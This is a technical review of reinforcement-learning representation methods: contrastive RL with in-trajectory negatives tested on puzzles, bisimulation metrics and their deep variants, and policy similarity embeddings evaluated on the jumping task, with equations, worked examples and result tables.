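An agent seeing a Sokoban board for the first time cannot know that boxes move and walls don't, so CRTR does not try to identify the context. It draws several positive pairs from each trajectory in the batch, and the number per trajectory, $R$, is called the repetition factor. With a batch of 512 pairs and $R = 2$, the batch covers 256 trajectories, and each anchor has one negative from its own trajectory and 510 from others.

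An encoder that encodes only the walls can no longer separate the positive from that one in-trajectory negative. Its loss cannot fall below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and nearly all the remaining gradient comes from the pair it cannot separate. To reduce the loss further, it has to encode something that changes during the game.

Recording the walls still rules out the other 510 negatives, however, so the practical loss, unlike the idealised one, does not strictly remove the context. It only discourages embeddings that record the walls and nothing else. In Sokoban this was enough to change the embeddings a great deal. States at similar stages of different games now lay near each other, and distances followed the number of steps much more closely.

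A repetition factor of 2 improved performance in every environment that Ziarko and colleagues tested. Higher values lowered performance only slightly in Sokoban but severely in many of the other environments. False negatives are a likely reason, because two states from the same trajectory can be very close together. The Rubik's Cube trajectories were only 21 moves long, and two states drawn at random from one of them are at most one move apart about 13% of the time.

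The way the in-trajectory negatives enter the loss also matters. Ziarko and colleagues tried adding one extra negative per anchor, taken from the start, the end or a random point of its trajectory. None of these versions worked in Sokoban. On the Cube, a version that rescaled the extra scores matched CRTR after 10 scrambling moves but fell behind after 15 and 20. They attribute this to the extra negative having no anchor of its own, so training only pushes it away and it can drift arbitrarily far. In CRTR, every negative is also the positive of another anchor, which pulls it back. Using only in-trajectory negatives also made performance worse.

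The Cube has no context in the strict sense, because a player can get from any position to any other. But one turn of a face moves only 8 of the 20 movable pieces, so positions a few moves apart share many stickers. In the more scrambled part of a trajectory, counting matching stickers was enough to classify pairs with 90% accuracy. The unchanged stickers act as a temporary context. A negative from the same trajectory tends to share more stickers with the anchor than a negative from another scramble does, so counting matches works less well and the encoder has to learn more about how the moves combine.

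### Results on five puzzles

Ziarko and colleagues tested CRTR on Sokoban, the Rubik's Cube, the N-Puzzle, Lights Out and Digit Jumper. Their N-Puzzle has 15 sliding tiles in a four-by-four grid. In Lights Out, pressing a cell switches that cell and its neighbours, and the player has to turn every light off. In Digit Jumper, the number on each cell sets the length of the next jump, and the board stays fixed throughout a game, as the walls do in Sokoban.

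The agent knows the rules, so instead of learning a policy it can compute the position after each legal move, embed those positions and compare their distances to the goal. The main experiments used these distances to guide best-first search, which always expands the most promising position found so far. The tests used 1,000 newly generated boards per puzzle and five training seeds. They measure zero-shot generalisation to new boards of the same kind, which have new layouts in Sokoban and Digit Jumper.

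The paper compares CRTR with plain contrastive RL using the same network, with a supervised network that predicts the number of steps between two states, and with DeepCubeA, which learns a value function by repeatedly looking one move ahead. CRTR improved on plain contrastive RL in all five puzzles. The gains were largest in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two with a fixed context, as expected from the theory. CRTR's lead over all three methods together was less clear. The paper claims that CRTR wins on four of the five puzzles, without naming the exception, and describes it as strictly the best on only two. The supervised network and DeepCubeA did much worse on the Cube and Lights Out.

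Ziarko and colleagues also tried the embeddings without search. The agent moved to the neighbouring position that looked nearest the goal, avoiding positions it had already visited. The table compares results with and without search on the puzzles for which the paper gives exact figures.

| Test | CRTR | Plain contrastive RL | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with search, share solved | 63% | 54% | 0% |
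| Cube with search, average moves | 57 | 63 | – |
| Cube without search, average moves | 449 | 1,830 | fails |
| 15-tile puzzle without search, average moves | 82 | 120 | 1,054 |

Search limited to 6,000 positions solved 63% of the scrambled cubes. Without search, the greedy agent solved them all, but its solutions were about eight times as long. No scramble needs more than 26 quarter turns, and even beginners' methods take about 100 moves. Some of the agent's solutions assembled small blocks of matching pieces first, as human solvers do, although it had learned only from random moves. Search probably solves fewer cubes because it keeps returning to positions that only look close to the goal, while the greedy agent always moves on.

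On the 15-tile puzzle, the solutions were shorter than the 150-move training trajectories, which Ziarko and colleagues take as evidence of stitching. This evidence is fairly weak, because a random walk of 150 moves usually ends at a position that can be reached from the start in far fewer moves.

The greedy agent solved nearly every board in four of the puzzles but did badly in Sokoban. Ziarko and colleagues attribute this to dead ends, such as a box pushed into a corner that no move can get it out of. The training data contained only successful games, so the encoder was never trained on dead ends. The distance between two embeddings is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent the fact that a push is irreversible.

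### When the agent needs the context

Walls determine which moves are possible, but these agents get the legal moves from the rules of the game. This partly explains why they do better with an embedding that leaves out walls. A policy network without those rules would need a source of information about walls other than the embedding.

The encoder can also lower the loss by using the walls. Suppose the player stands two squares from a box, with open floor between them in one maze and a wall between them in another, where the way round takes twelve moves. The best score $\log\,[p(x_+|x)/p(x_+|c)]$ differs between the two mazes, but an encoder that ignored the wall would give both the same score. Drawing negatives from the same maze therefore removes the benefit of identifying the maze but keeps the benefit of representing how its walls affect the route.

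The danger is greater when part of the context determines the right action but doesn't affect what happens in the training data. For example, a lamp that stays lit throughout an episode might show which of two bins a robot should use. If the data come from random behaviour, the lamp doesn't help predict where the arm will go, and all the in-trajectory negatives show the same lamp. The encoder can therefore drop it, and then no policy built on the embedding can choose the right bin. Negatives from other trajectories would have made the encoder keep it. If the data came from a competent robot, the lamp would help predict the arm's movements, so the encoder would have a reason to keep it. Sokoban's target squares are also part of the context, but the search receives a goal position that shows the boxes on their targets.

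Slowly changing features can be useful too. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained a stack of models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's slowly changing position and lost the fast motion of its legs. Planning with three levels instead of one raised success from 18% to 73%. If a trajectory is so short that the robot hardly leaves its corridor, negatives drawn from that trajectory would do little to make the encoder record which corridor the robot is in.

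### Tests and alternatives from 2026

Gulati and Nemenman repeated the moving-dot experiment and added videos of a real pendulum, drawing negatives only from within each trajectory. With a background fixed in each video, ordinary negatives gave errors that approached random guessing as the noise grew, while in-trajectory negatives did about as well as a network trained directly on the true positions. In-trajectory negatives did worst when the noise took about as long to change as the trajectory lasted (17 frames in the main test), because the noise was then neither constant nor fast-changing. Longer trajectories reduced this error but did not improve results with ordinary negatives.

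This success seems to conflict with Ziarko and colleagues' finding that using only in-trajectory negatives does harm. The results probably differ because the trajectories cover different shares of the possible states. Gulati and Nemenman stress that each trajectory has to pass through a representative range of states. A wandering dot does so within a few frames, but a 21-move scramble visits 22 of the Cube's $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, so most useful comparisons involve states from different scrambles. Gulati and Nemenman also warn that if a pendulum swings through more than one period, the loss pushes apart moments that are physically identical.

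Results in robot control are mixed. Ziarko and colleagues found that, on recorded movements of a robot hand, the correlation between embedding distance and time was above 0.9 with CRTR and between 0.5 and 0.8 with plain contrastive RL. They did not test whether this improved control. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods as controllers on 12 tasks, including air hockey and moving objects with a robot arm. CRTR did better on six and worse on six. Its success rate at sweeping an object into a hole was 91%, against 80.5% for plain contrastive RL, but at inserting a peg it was 37% against 43%. The comparison used a repetition factor of 8, well above the recommended 2, so it may understate CRTR's performance.

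Shen and colleagues' own method also draws repeatedly from one trajectory, but it favours positives from just before or just after the robot touches the object. It beat CRTR on 11 of the 12 tasks and raised success at picking up and placing an object from 30.5% to 57%. The method requires the positions of the robot and the object, and a rough estimate of how close they must be to interact.

Another way to make the encoder capture time is to train it directly on the number of steps. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trains the distance between a state-action embedding and a goal embedding to equal $-\tau\ln\gamma$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps the agent took to reach the goal. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a goal 100 steps away should be at distance 0.1 and one 500 steps away at 0.5. The encoder cannot produce these differences just by recognising the maze. The method still pushes goals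 from other trajectories to a distance of about 1 or more, although the paper acknowledges that some may be closer. On seven walking and maze tasks, it typically matched the final performance of the best competing method with less than a third of the training. Each task had a single layout, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on data that mix many layouts.

The problem also affects models that predict the next embedding without negatives, and *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) calls it unsolved for them. In its test on a simulated robot arm, noise fixed within each episode stopped one such recent model from learning any of the environment's dynamics, and a linear probe could not recover the position of the arm or the cube. Zhang and colleagues handled real robot videos, where the scene changes with every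 episode, by also training the model to predict the action taken between two embeddings. Sobal and colleagues had found that action prediction resists fixed noise but captures only what the agent controls, which is why an encoder missed the falling fruit in Rakelly and colleagues' game. A loss without negatives cannot directly use in-trajectory negatives, and Gulati and Nemenman leave open whether an equivalent exists.

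## Bisimulation metrics, which compare states by rewards and transitions

Drawing negatives from the same maze makes it harder for an encoder to rely on the walls, but it doesn't determine which states in two different mazes correspond. Bisimulation, an idea older than deep RL, provides a rule for this without using positives or negatives. Two states are bisimilar, regardless of how they look, if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability in both of leading to any given group of bisimilar states.

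This yes-or-no test is too sensitive for practical use, because changing one reward by a millionth can stop two states from being bisimilar. In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced it with the bisimulation metric, a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and small for nearly bisimilar ones.

### The distance between two short chains

The simplest version assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$. If $r^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ and $P^\pi(\cdot|s)$ is the distribution of the next state, the distance is

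$$d^\pi(s,s') = |r^\pi(s)-r^\pi(s')| + \gamma\,W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot|s),\,P^\pi(\cdot|s')\big).$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution over next states is a set of piles of earth, $W$ is the least work needed to turn the first set into the second, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. That distance is $d^\pi$ itself, so the definition is recursive. One can solve it by setting all distances to zero, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the distances converge to a single answer.

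Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$. In chain A, state $a_1$ gives a reward of 0 and always leads to $a_2$, which gives a reward of 1. In chain B, state $b_1$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to $b_2$ with probability 0.8 or to $b_3$ with probability 0.2. State $b_2$ gives a reward of 1, and $b_3$ gives a reward of 0. Both chains end after the second state.

It is easiest to work backwards. $a_2$ and $b_2$ pay the same and both lead to the end, so their distance is 0, while $a_2$ and $b_3$ are at distance 1. After $a_1$, all the probability lies on $a_2$. The cheapest way to turn this into the distribution after $b_1$ is to move 0.8 to $b_2$ for free and 0.2 to $b_3$ over a distance of 1, which costs 0.2. So

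$$d^\pi(a_1,b_1) = |0-0| + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18.$$

The values of $a_1$ and $b_1$ are 0.9 and 0.72, which also differ by 0.18. In general, the difference in value can't exceed the distance, but it can be much smaller. If chain C gives a reward of 1 in its first state and 0 in its second, its first state has a value of 1, only 0.1 more than $a_1$. Yet the two states are $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ apart, because the metric also depends on when the rewards arrive.

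### Which actions count

The original metric has no fixed policy. It compares the two states under each action separately and takes the largest result:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),P(\cdot|s',a)\big)\Big).$$

The bisimulation metric bounds the difference between two states' optimal values. But because it takes a maximum over actions, it separates states that differ only under an action no sensible agent would take, and the maximum is hard to compute when actions are continuous. Castro's fixed-policy version from 2020 avoids both problems by averaging over the policy's actions.

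But the averaging can treat states that need different actions as identical, the same flaw as in state-only information. In Rakelly and colleagues' four-state example, $s_0$ and $s_3$ need opposite actions, yet their fixed-policy distance is zero under random actions, because both lead to the reward half the time, and under the optimal policy, because both always lead to it. The original metric keeps them at least $\gamma$ apart. A "lax" version, which pairs each action in one state with the closest match in the other, again gives zero. This is useful for an agent that can translate actions between mirror-image rooms, but harmful for one that copies them unchanged.

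Bisimulation can merge states that a representation preserving forward information must keep distinct. For example, two ledges in different levels are at distance zero if the same actions lead to the same rewards from both.

### Embeddings that copy the metric

An agent that learns from images can't compute the distance between every pair of states. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced, trains an encoder so that distances between embeddings approximate the metric. It draws a batch from the replay buffer, pairs each observation with one from a shuffled copy of the batch, and minimises

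$$\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1 - |r_i-r_j| - \gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

$\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next embedding as a normal distribution. The bars mark embeddings through which no gradient flows. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for normal distributions. When the coordinates are independent, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, $W_2$ equals $\sqrt{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|\sigma_i-\sigma_j\|^2}$.

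If two observations have rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, and their predicted next embeddings are 1 apart, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the target distance between their current embeddings is $|0.5 - 0.2| + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.29$. Training pulls the current embeddings together if they are 2 apart and pushes them apart if they are 1 apart. InfoNCE, by contrast, only ranks the candidates for one anchor. With DBC's loss, a matching situation from another moment is no longer a false negative, because its target distance from the anchor is close to zero if the agent acts the same way in both.

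The drawback of bisimulation metrics is that they depend on reward. If every reward in the data is zero, an encoder that maps all observations to a single point has a bisimulation loss of zero. The negatives in a contrastive loss rule out this collapse.

DBC's encoder also learns from SAC's critic. On DMControl tasks with plain backgrounds, an agent that learned to reconstruct its images generally did best. When natural video played behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than reconstruction and CPC. In a simulated driving task, DBC travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and next embeddings, but DeepMDP crashed less violently. The learning curves are based on three seeds.

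Zhang and colleagues also trained an encoder on walking, then froze it and reused it for standing and running. They proved that an exact bisimulation embedding keeps everything that influences the original reward, so it can be used for another reward that depends on some of the same things. An encoder trained on walking would probably be useless for picking up objects. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise concludes that, for pre-training, bisimulation suits a known reward better than an unknown future task.

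Later methods estimate or represent the distance differently. MICo replaces the optimal transport plan with independent draws of the two next states, which an agent can take directly from its replay buffer. A state can then have a positive distance from itself. In the example above, two independently drawn next states of $b_1$ differ 32% of the time, so $b_1$ is $0.9 \times 0.32 = 0.288$ from itself but only 0.18 from $a_1$. SimSR keeps MICo's independent draws but measures the angle between embeddings, which makes every self-distance zero. RAP corrects for the extra reward differences that come from randomly chosen actions, and DBC-normed limits the length of the embeddings.

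### What the metric loss adds

Most of these methods also train the encoder in other ways, so a high return doesn't show that the metric loss helped. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared the five methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 task configurations built from DMControl. Of these, 200 combined ten levels of random noise with 20 tasks that use the simulator's state, and 84 combined six backgrounds with 14 image tasks. Another 30 used a random matrix to mix the state with the noise, and 56 tested agents on backgrounds they had not seen in training.

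The researchers measured how well an encoder ignores noise as well as how much reward the agent earns. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average distance between the embeddings of two observations with the same underlying state but different noise, and $D_{\text{neg}}$ the average distance for two randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

$$\text{DF} = \frac{D_{\text{neg}}-D_{\text{pos}}}{D_{\text{neg}}+D_{\text{pos}}}.$$

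An encoder scores 1 if it ignores the noise completely, and 0.6 if random pairs are on average four times as far apart as matching pairs.

SimSR did best on most state-based tasks and RAP on most image tasks, while DBC consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP were strong on both kinds of task, though neither has a metric loss. RAP's success is also weak evidence for metric learning, because its published settings give one part of the distance a weight of one in a million, which Luo and colleagues say almost disables that part. Greyscale video, the usual test in earlier papers, was not much harder than a plain background. Even plain SAC's performance dropped little when the test videos were new.

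SimSR's advantage came largely from two other components, self-prediction and normalisation. Self-prediction trains the encoder so that a model can predict the next embedding from the current embedding and action. Removing it from a basic version of SimSR hurt performance badly. Normalisation keeps the embeddings on a common scale, which SimSR does by giving every embedding a length of 1. Luo and colleagues added a different kind, layer normalisation, to every agent on six state-based tasks, and the table shows scores averaged over those tasks.

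| Agent | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |

DeepMDP more than doubled its score and caught up with SimSR. SimSR gained nothing, presumably because it already normalised its embeddings.

To measure the effect of the metric loss alone, Luo and colleagues used only that loss to train a separate encoder on data gathered by a SAC agent, which never used the encoder. All the methods learned from the same kind of agent, so differences in their policies could not affect the result. In this setting, the metric losses removed some noise, but less than self-prediction did by itself. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not further improve the denoising factor.

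The two approaches overlap, which may be part of the explanation. If an embedding is enough to predict the reward and the next embedding for every action, it meets the two conditions for bisimulation. DeepMDP trains for those conditions directly, without estimating distances.

The estimates also differ from the theoretical metric. The original metric, computed exactly, would ignore irrelevant noise, but all five methods approximate fixed-policy distances, which can depend on it. Suppose two actions are equally good, but one gives its reward immediately and the other gives it later. An optimal policy could pick the first when the background is blue and the second when it is red. The immediate rewards would then differ, so the fixed-policy metric would separate two observations that differ only in background colour. The methods also use a learned transition model or data from earlier policies,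 which adds error.

The isolated tests used state-based tasks with noise redrawn at every step. No model can predict such noise, which probably favours self-prediction. The ranking might differ if the noise stayed fixed throughout an episode. Luo and colleagues also used only SAC and focused on robot movement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the metric's usual reward difference is imprecise and that its weight relative to future differences should change during training. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a model that predicts embeddings, to remove visual details that remain when the model is trained on prediction alone.

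Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, had the agent learn the distance between embeddings, with weights that depend on the pair. In a version of DBC, this raised the score on cheetah-run from 350 to 524 and on hopper-hop from 33 to 181. The form of the distance matters because an unrestricted network can learn to output the right number for each pair while the encoder stays the same. When Roh and colleagues froze the encoder, such a network still reduced the metric loss quickly, but their restricted distance could not reach a low loss. Agents trained with the unrestricted network also did much worse on walker-walk, so a low metric loss doesn't prove that an embedding is good. The results show that some metric losses are better than others, but they don't include a controlled comparison with self-prediction and normalisation.

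### Distances between environments

Nothing in the definition requires the two states to belong to the same environment. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state $s$ of one MDP and a state $s'$ of another as

$$d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s') = \max_a\Big(|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_{d^{1\text{-}2}}\big(P_1(\cdot|s,a),P_2(\cdot|s',a)\big)\Big).$$

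Earlier work had combined both MDPs into one large MDP and used the ordinary metric, which also computes distances within each environment. With 100 states in each, that means computing distances for 40,000 ordered pairs instead of only the 10,000 between environments. Other work had defined distances directly between states of the two MDPs, but without establishing which properties of a distance still hold.

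Tao and colleagues proved that it obeys a triangle inequality across three environments:

$$d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s') \le d^{1\text{-}3}(s,s'') + d^{3\text{-}2}(s'',s').$$

The proof joins a transport plan from environment 1 to environment 3 with one from 3 to 2, which gives a valid plan from 1 to 2. The optimal plan from 1 to 2 has a total transport distance no greater than that of this combined plan, so the triangle inequality continues to hold in each round of the recursive calculation. An engineer could therefore bound the distance between a rough simulator and the real world by adding the distances from each to a better simulator.

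The metric also bounds how badly a policy can do in a new environment. Suppose a function $f$ matches each state of the target environment to one in the source, and the agent acts as it would in the matched state. Its regret, the value it loses compared with the best policy for the target, satisfies

$$\max_{s'}|V_2^*(s')-V_2^\pi(s')| \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_{s'}d^{1\text{-}2}(f(s'),s') + \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_s|V_1^*(s)-V_1^\pi(s)|.$$

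The first term covers the mismatch between the environments, and the second covers the policy's shortcomings in the source environment. The distance is multiplied by 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and by 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The distance itself can grow in the same way. If two environments have the same transitions, and their rewards lie between 0 and 1 but differ by 0.01 at every step, the distance between matching states is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For a policy that is optimal in the source, the regret bound is 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the maximum possible value is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 200, which is useless because the maximum possible value is 100. The true regret at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most 2, since the difference in rewards changes the value of any policy by at most 1.

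*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) reports the same pattern in experiments on random MDPs with 20 states, where the bound held in every trial but was loose at large $\gamma$. Twice the largest distance, without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, also exceeded the true regret in every trial, though nobody has proved that it always does. This later paper uses the lax form of the metric, which tightens the bound and lets the two environments have different actions.

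Without discounting, the recursive equation can have infinitely many solutions. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) solves this by defining the distance as the value of a game. One player picks one of the two states and an action in it to expose a difference. The other replies with an action in the other state and a way of pairing up the next states. The first player collects the difference in reward, and play moves to the next pair. This game has a single value even at $\gamma = 1$, but the value can be infinite, as it is for two states that give rewards of 1 and 0 forever.

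A larger difficulty for generalisation is that the metric compares rewards, while a policy only has to select the right actions. Suppose an agent in a corridor must keep walking right to reach a goal with a reward of 1. The reward is 5 steps away in one level and 10 in another. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the two starting states are $0.9^5 + 0.9^{10} = 0.94$ apart under the optimal policy, almost as far apart as a state with an immediate reward of 1 and a state that never leads to a reward. Agarwal and colleagues' policy similarity metric keeps the recursion but compares optimal actions instead of rewards, so it can treat the two starting states as alike.

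## Policy similarity embeddings, which match states by optimal behaviour across environments

Agarwal and colleagues trained policy similarity embeddings (PSEs) with a contrastive loss. They chose the positive for each anchor using their policy similarity metric (PSM), which compares optimal actions instead of rewards. The anchor and its positive come from different environments, so training can directly teach an encoder to represent a ledge in level 3 and a ledge in level 40 similarly when both require the same jump.

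### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Take a state $x$ in one environment and a state $y$ in another, each with its own optimal policy. Their distance is

$$d^*(x,y) = \mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\,W_{d^*}\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot|x),\,P^{\pi^*}(\cdot|y)\big).$$

DIST measures how differently the two policies choose actions. For discrete actions it is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the policies give every action the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same action. For continuous actions it is the sum of the differences between the two mean actions. $W$ is again the Wasserstein distance, and the recursion has a single solution for the same reason as before. Two states are at distance 0 when the optimal policies act alike in both and keep acting alike afterwards. The agent walks right at every step in both corridors, so their starting states are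 at distance 0.

Because bisimulation compares rewards, it can also place a state closest to one that needs a different action. Suppose two environments each require action $a_0$ and then action $a_1$, and each correct action earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fixed-policy bisimulation distance between the two starting states is $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$. The first environment's starting state is only $2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$ from the second environment's middle state, which needs a different action. The PSM distance between the two starting states is 0. Agarwal and colleagues proved that states at PSM distance 0 can be almost as far apart under bisimulation as the range of rewards allows.

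Because the PSM leaves out reward, states at distance 0 may have very different values even though they share their optimal actions. In Rakelly and colleagues' terms, an embedding that merges them is $\pi^*$-sufficient but may not be $Q^*$-sufficient. In experiments with continuous actions, Agarwal and colleagues applied the loss to the last hidden layer of the actor, which doesn't have to estimate values.

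### Distances in the jumping task

Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen introduced the jumping task in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (2018). A block must cross a 60-by-60-pixel screen from the left edge to the right without touching an obstacle. It can move right or jump. A jump always follows the same path, 15 pixels up and down again, so only one take-off position clears the obstacle. Levels differ in obstacle position and floor height.

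The optimal action is "right" at every step except one, which makes PSM easy to work out by hand. Suppose $x$ is $i$ steps before its jump and $y$ is $j$ steps before its own. If $i = j$, the two policies always agree and the distance is 0. Otherwise they disagree exactly twice, once at each jump, so

$$d^*(x,y) = \gamma^i + \gamma^j.$$

If two states are $k$ and $k+1$ steps from their jumps, the distance between them is $\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 1.99 when the nearer state is at its jump and 1.80 when it is ten steps away. Every action after the jump is "right", so the distance between any two post-jump states is 0, and the distance from a post-jump state to one $i$ steps before its jump is $\gamma^i$.

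Floor height does not affect these distances. Before the jump, they depend only on the number of steps to the take-off point, which is what the agent needs to know.

In this task, bisimulation under the optimal policy instead matches states by the agent's horizontal position. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step and 100 for reaching the right edge, and a jump carries it rightwards as well as upwards, so its future rewards depend only on that position. Two states with the same horizontal position are at distance 0 even if the agent must jump in one and keep walking in the other.

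### A bound on copied behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues proved a theorem about a simple way to transfer a policy. The agent knows the optimal policy for environment $\mathcal{X}$ and has to act in environment $\mathcal{Y}$. In each state $y$, it finds the nearest state $\tilde x_y$ of $\mathcal{X}$ under PSM and copies the optimal action from there. If $\tilde\pi$ is the copied policy and $Y_t$ is the state it reaches after $t$ steps from $y$, then

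$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\tilde\pi(Y_t),\pi^*(Y_t)\big)\Big] \le \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d^*(\tilde x_y,y).$$

TV is the total variation distance, so the left side adds up how much the copied policy disagrees with the optimal one, with later disagreements counting less. If the distance on the right is zero, the copied policy is optimal.

The factor comes from adding three bounds. Write the distance as $\delta + \gamma w$, where $\delta$ is the immediate disagreement and $w$ is the Wasserstein term. The copied policy disagrees by $\delta$ now. A wrong action may also lead to a wrong next state, after which the policy might disagree at every step, and the proof bounds this later disagreement by $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The third bound covers disagreement after a correct step. The transport plan pairs each next state in $\mathcal{Y}$ with states in $\mathcal{X}$,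 and the nearest match is at least as close as any of these, so the average distance to the nearest match is at most $w$. Applying the bound again from the next step gives $\gamma w(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. Since $1 + 2\gamma/(1-\gamma) = (1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, the three parts add up to the stated bound. The bound for wrong steps is larger than necessary, because the chance of a wrong next state is at most $\delta$. Using $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ instead would be enough, and the factor could then be $1/(1-\gamma)$.

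At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 199. The sum on the left cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the theorem is informative only when the distance is below $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is about 0.5 at this $\gamma$. An optimal run of the jumping task has 57 states in these experiments. Over so few steps, any two states that don't match exactly are more than 0.5 apart, so the theorem gives a guarantee for this task only when the match is exact.

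The theorem also bounds disagreement in actions rather than lost reward. These can differ because a single mistimed jump ends the game, but a wrong action elsewhere may not reduce the reward at all. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, converting the result into a bound on lost value can multiply it by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. The reward-based metric of Tao and colleagues bounds lost value directly.

An agent could not use this scheme in a new environment, because computing the distances requires the optimal policy for that environment, and an agent with that policy would not need to copy. The theorem gives a reason to use PSM matches as training pairs. In an unseen environment, the encoder has to recognise the right match from the image alone.

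### From distances to a contrastive loss

Agarwal and colleagues call their training procedure contrastive metric embeddings (CMEs). It works with any distance between states, and PSEs are the version that uses PSM. Each step picks two training environments and takes an optimal trajectory from each. Every state $y$ in one trajectory serves as an anchor, and all the states in the other are its candidates. The procedure converts distances into similarities between 0 and 1,

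$$\Gamma(x,y) = e^{-d(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the most similar candidate, $\tilde x_y$, becomes the positive. The loss for this anchor is

$$-\log\frac{\Gamma(\tilde x_y,y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde x_y,y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde x_y,y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde x_y,y)}+\sum_{x'\ne\tilde x_y}\big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\,e^{\lambda s(x',y)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly differences in $s$ affect the loss. The agent minimises this loss together with its usual loss. A small extra layer sits between the encoder and the contrastive loss, while the policy is a linear function of the encoder's output.

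This loss would be InfoNCE if every candidate had a weight of 1. The factor $1-\Gamma$ reduces the push on negatives whose optimal behaviour is similar to the anchor's. If $\beta = 1$, a negative at distance 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.10, and one at distance 2 gets 0.86. In the jumping task $\beta$ is 0.01, so nearly every weight is 0 or 1. This removes the false negatives that occur in other contrastive methods. For example, when the anchor is a state after the jump in one environment, all the candidates after the jump in the other environment match it equally well. One of them becomes the positive and the rest drop out of the loss.

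A low weight $\Gamma$ on the positive reduces the probability that the classifier gives it, which strengthens the gradient pulling the anchor towards it. An anchor with no good counterpart is therefore still drawn to the best candidate available. This happens in the jumping task when one obstacle is much further to the right than the other. The first states in the longer approach are further from their jump than any state in the shorter one, and their nearest match under PSM is a state from after the jump. The optimal action in both cases is "right", so the mismatch probably does little harm here.

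In PSEs, the anchor comes from one level and all its candidates come from another, so recognising the second level's floor height doesn't help to find the positive. The loss directly pulls corresponding states in the two levels together. Ziarko and colleagues achieved a similar effect with negatives from the anchor's own maze, but their positives came from that maze too.

### Learning from eighteen jumps

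The jumping task has 286 levels, one for each combination of 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights. Agarwal and colleagues trained their agent on 18 levels and tested it on the other 268. The agent learned by imitating optimal play rather than by trial and error, so its training data contained only 18 examples of a jump. They chose the training levels in three ways. The "wide" grid spreads them out, so most test levels fall between training levels. The "narrow" grid places them close together, so the agent has to extrapolate. The third set-up picks them at random.

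Some agents also trained with random convolution, which passes each image through a randomly drawn filter that changes colours and textures but leaves shapes recognisable. The table shows the percentage of test levels solved, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
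| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution + bisimulation embeddings | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution + PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

On the wide grid, random convolution alone solved 50.7% of the test levels. Adding PSEs raised this to 87.0% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 24 points to 10. Bisimulation transfer, a method from 2010, looks up each state's nearest match under the exact bisimulation metric. It was the only method in the table with full knowledge of the test levels' rewards and dynamics, but it still did worse than PSEs on the wide and random grids.

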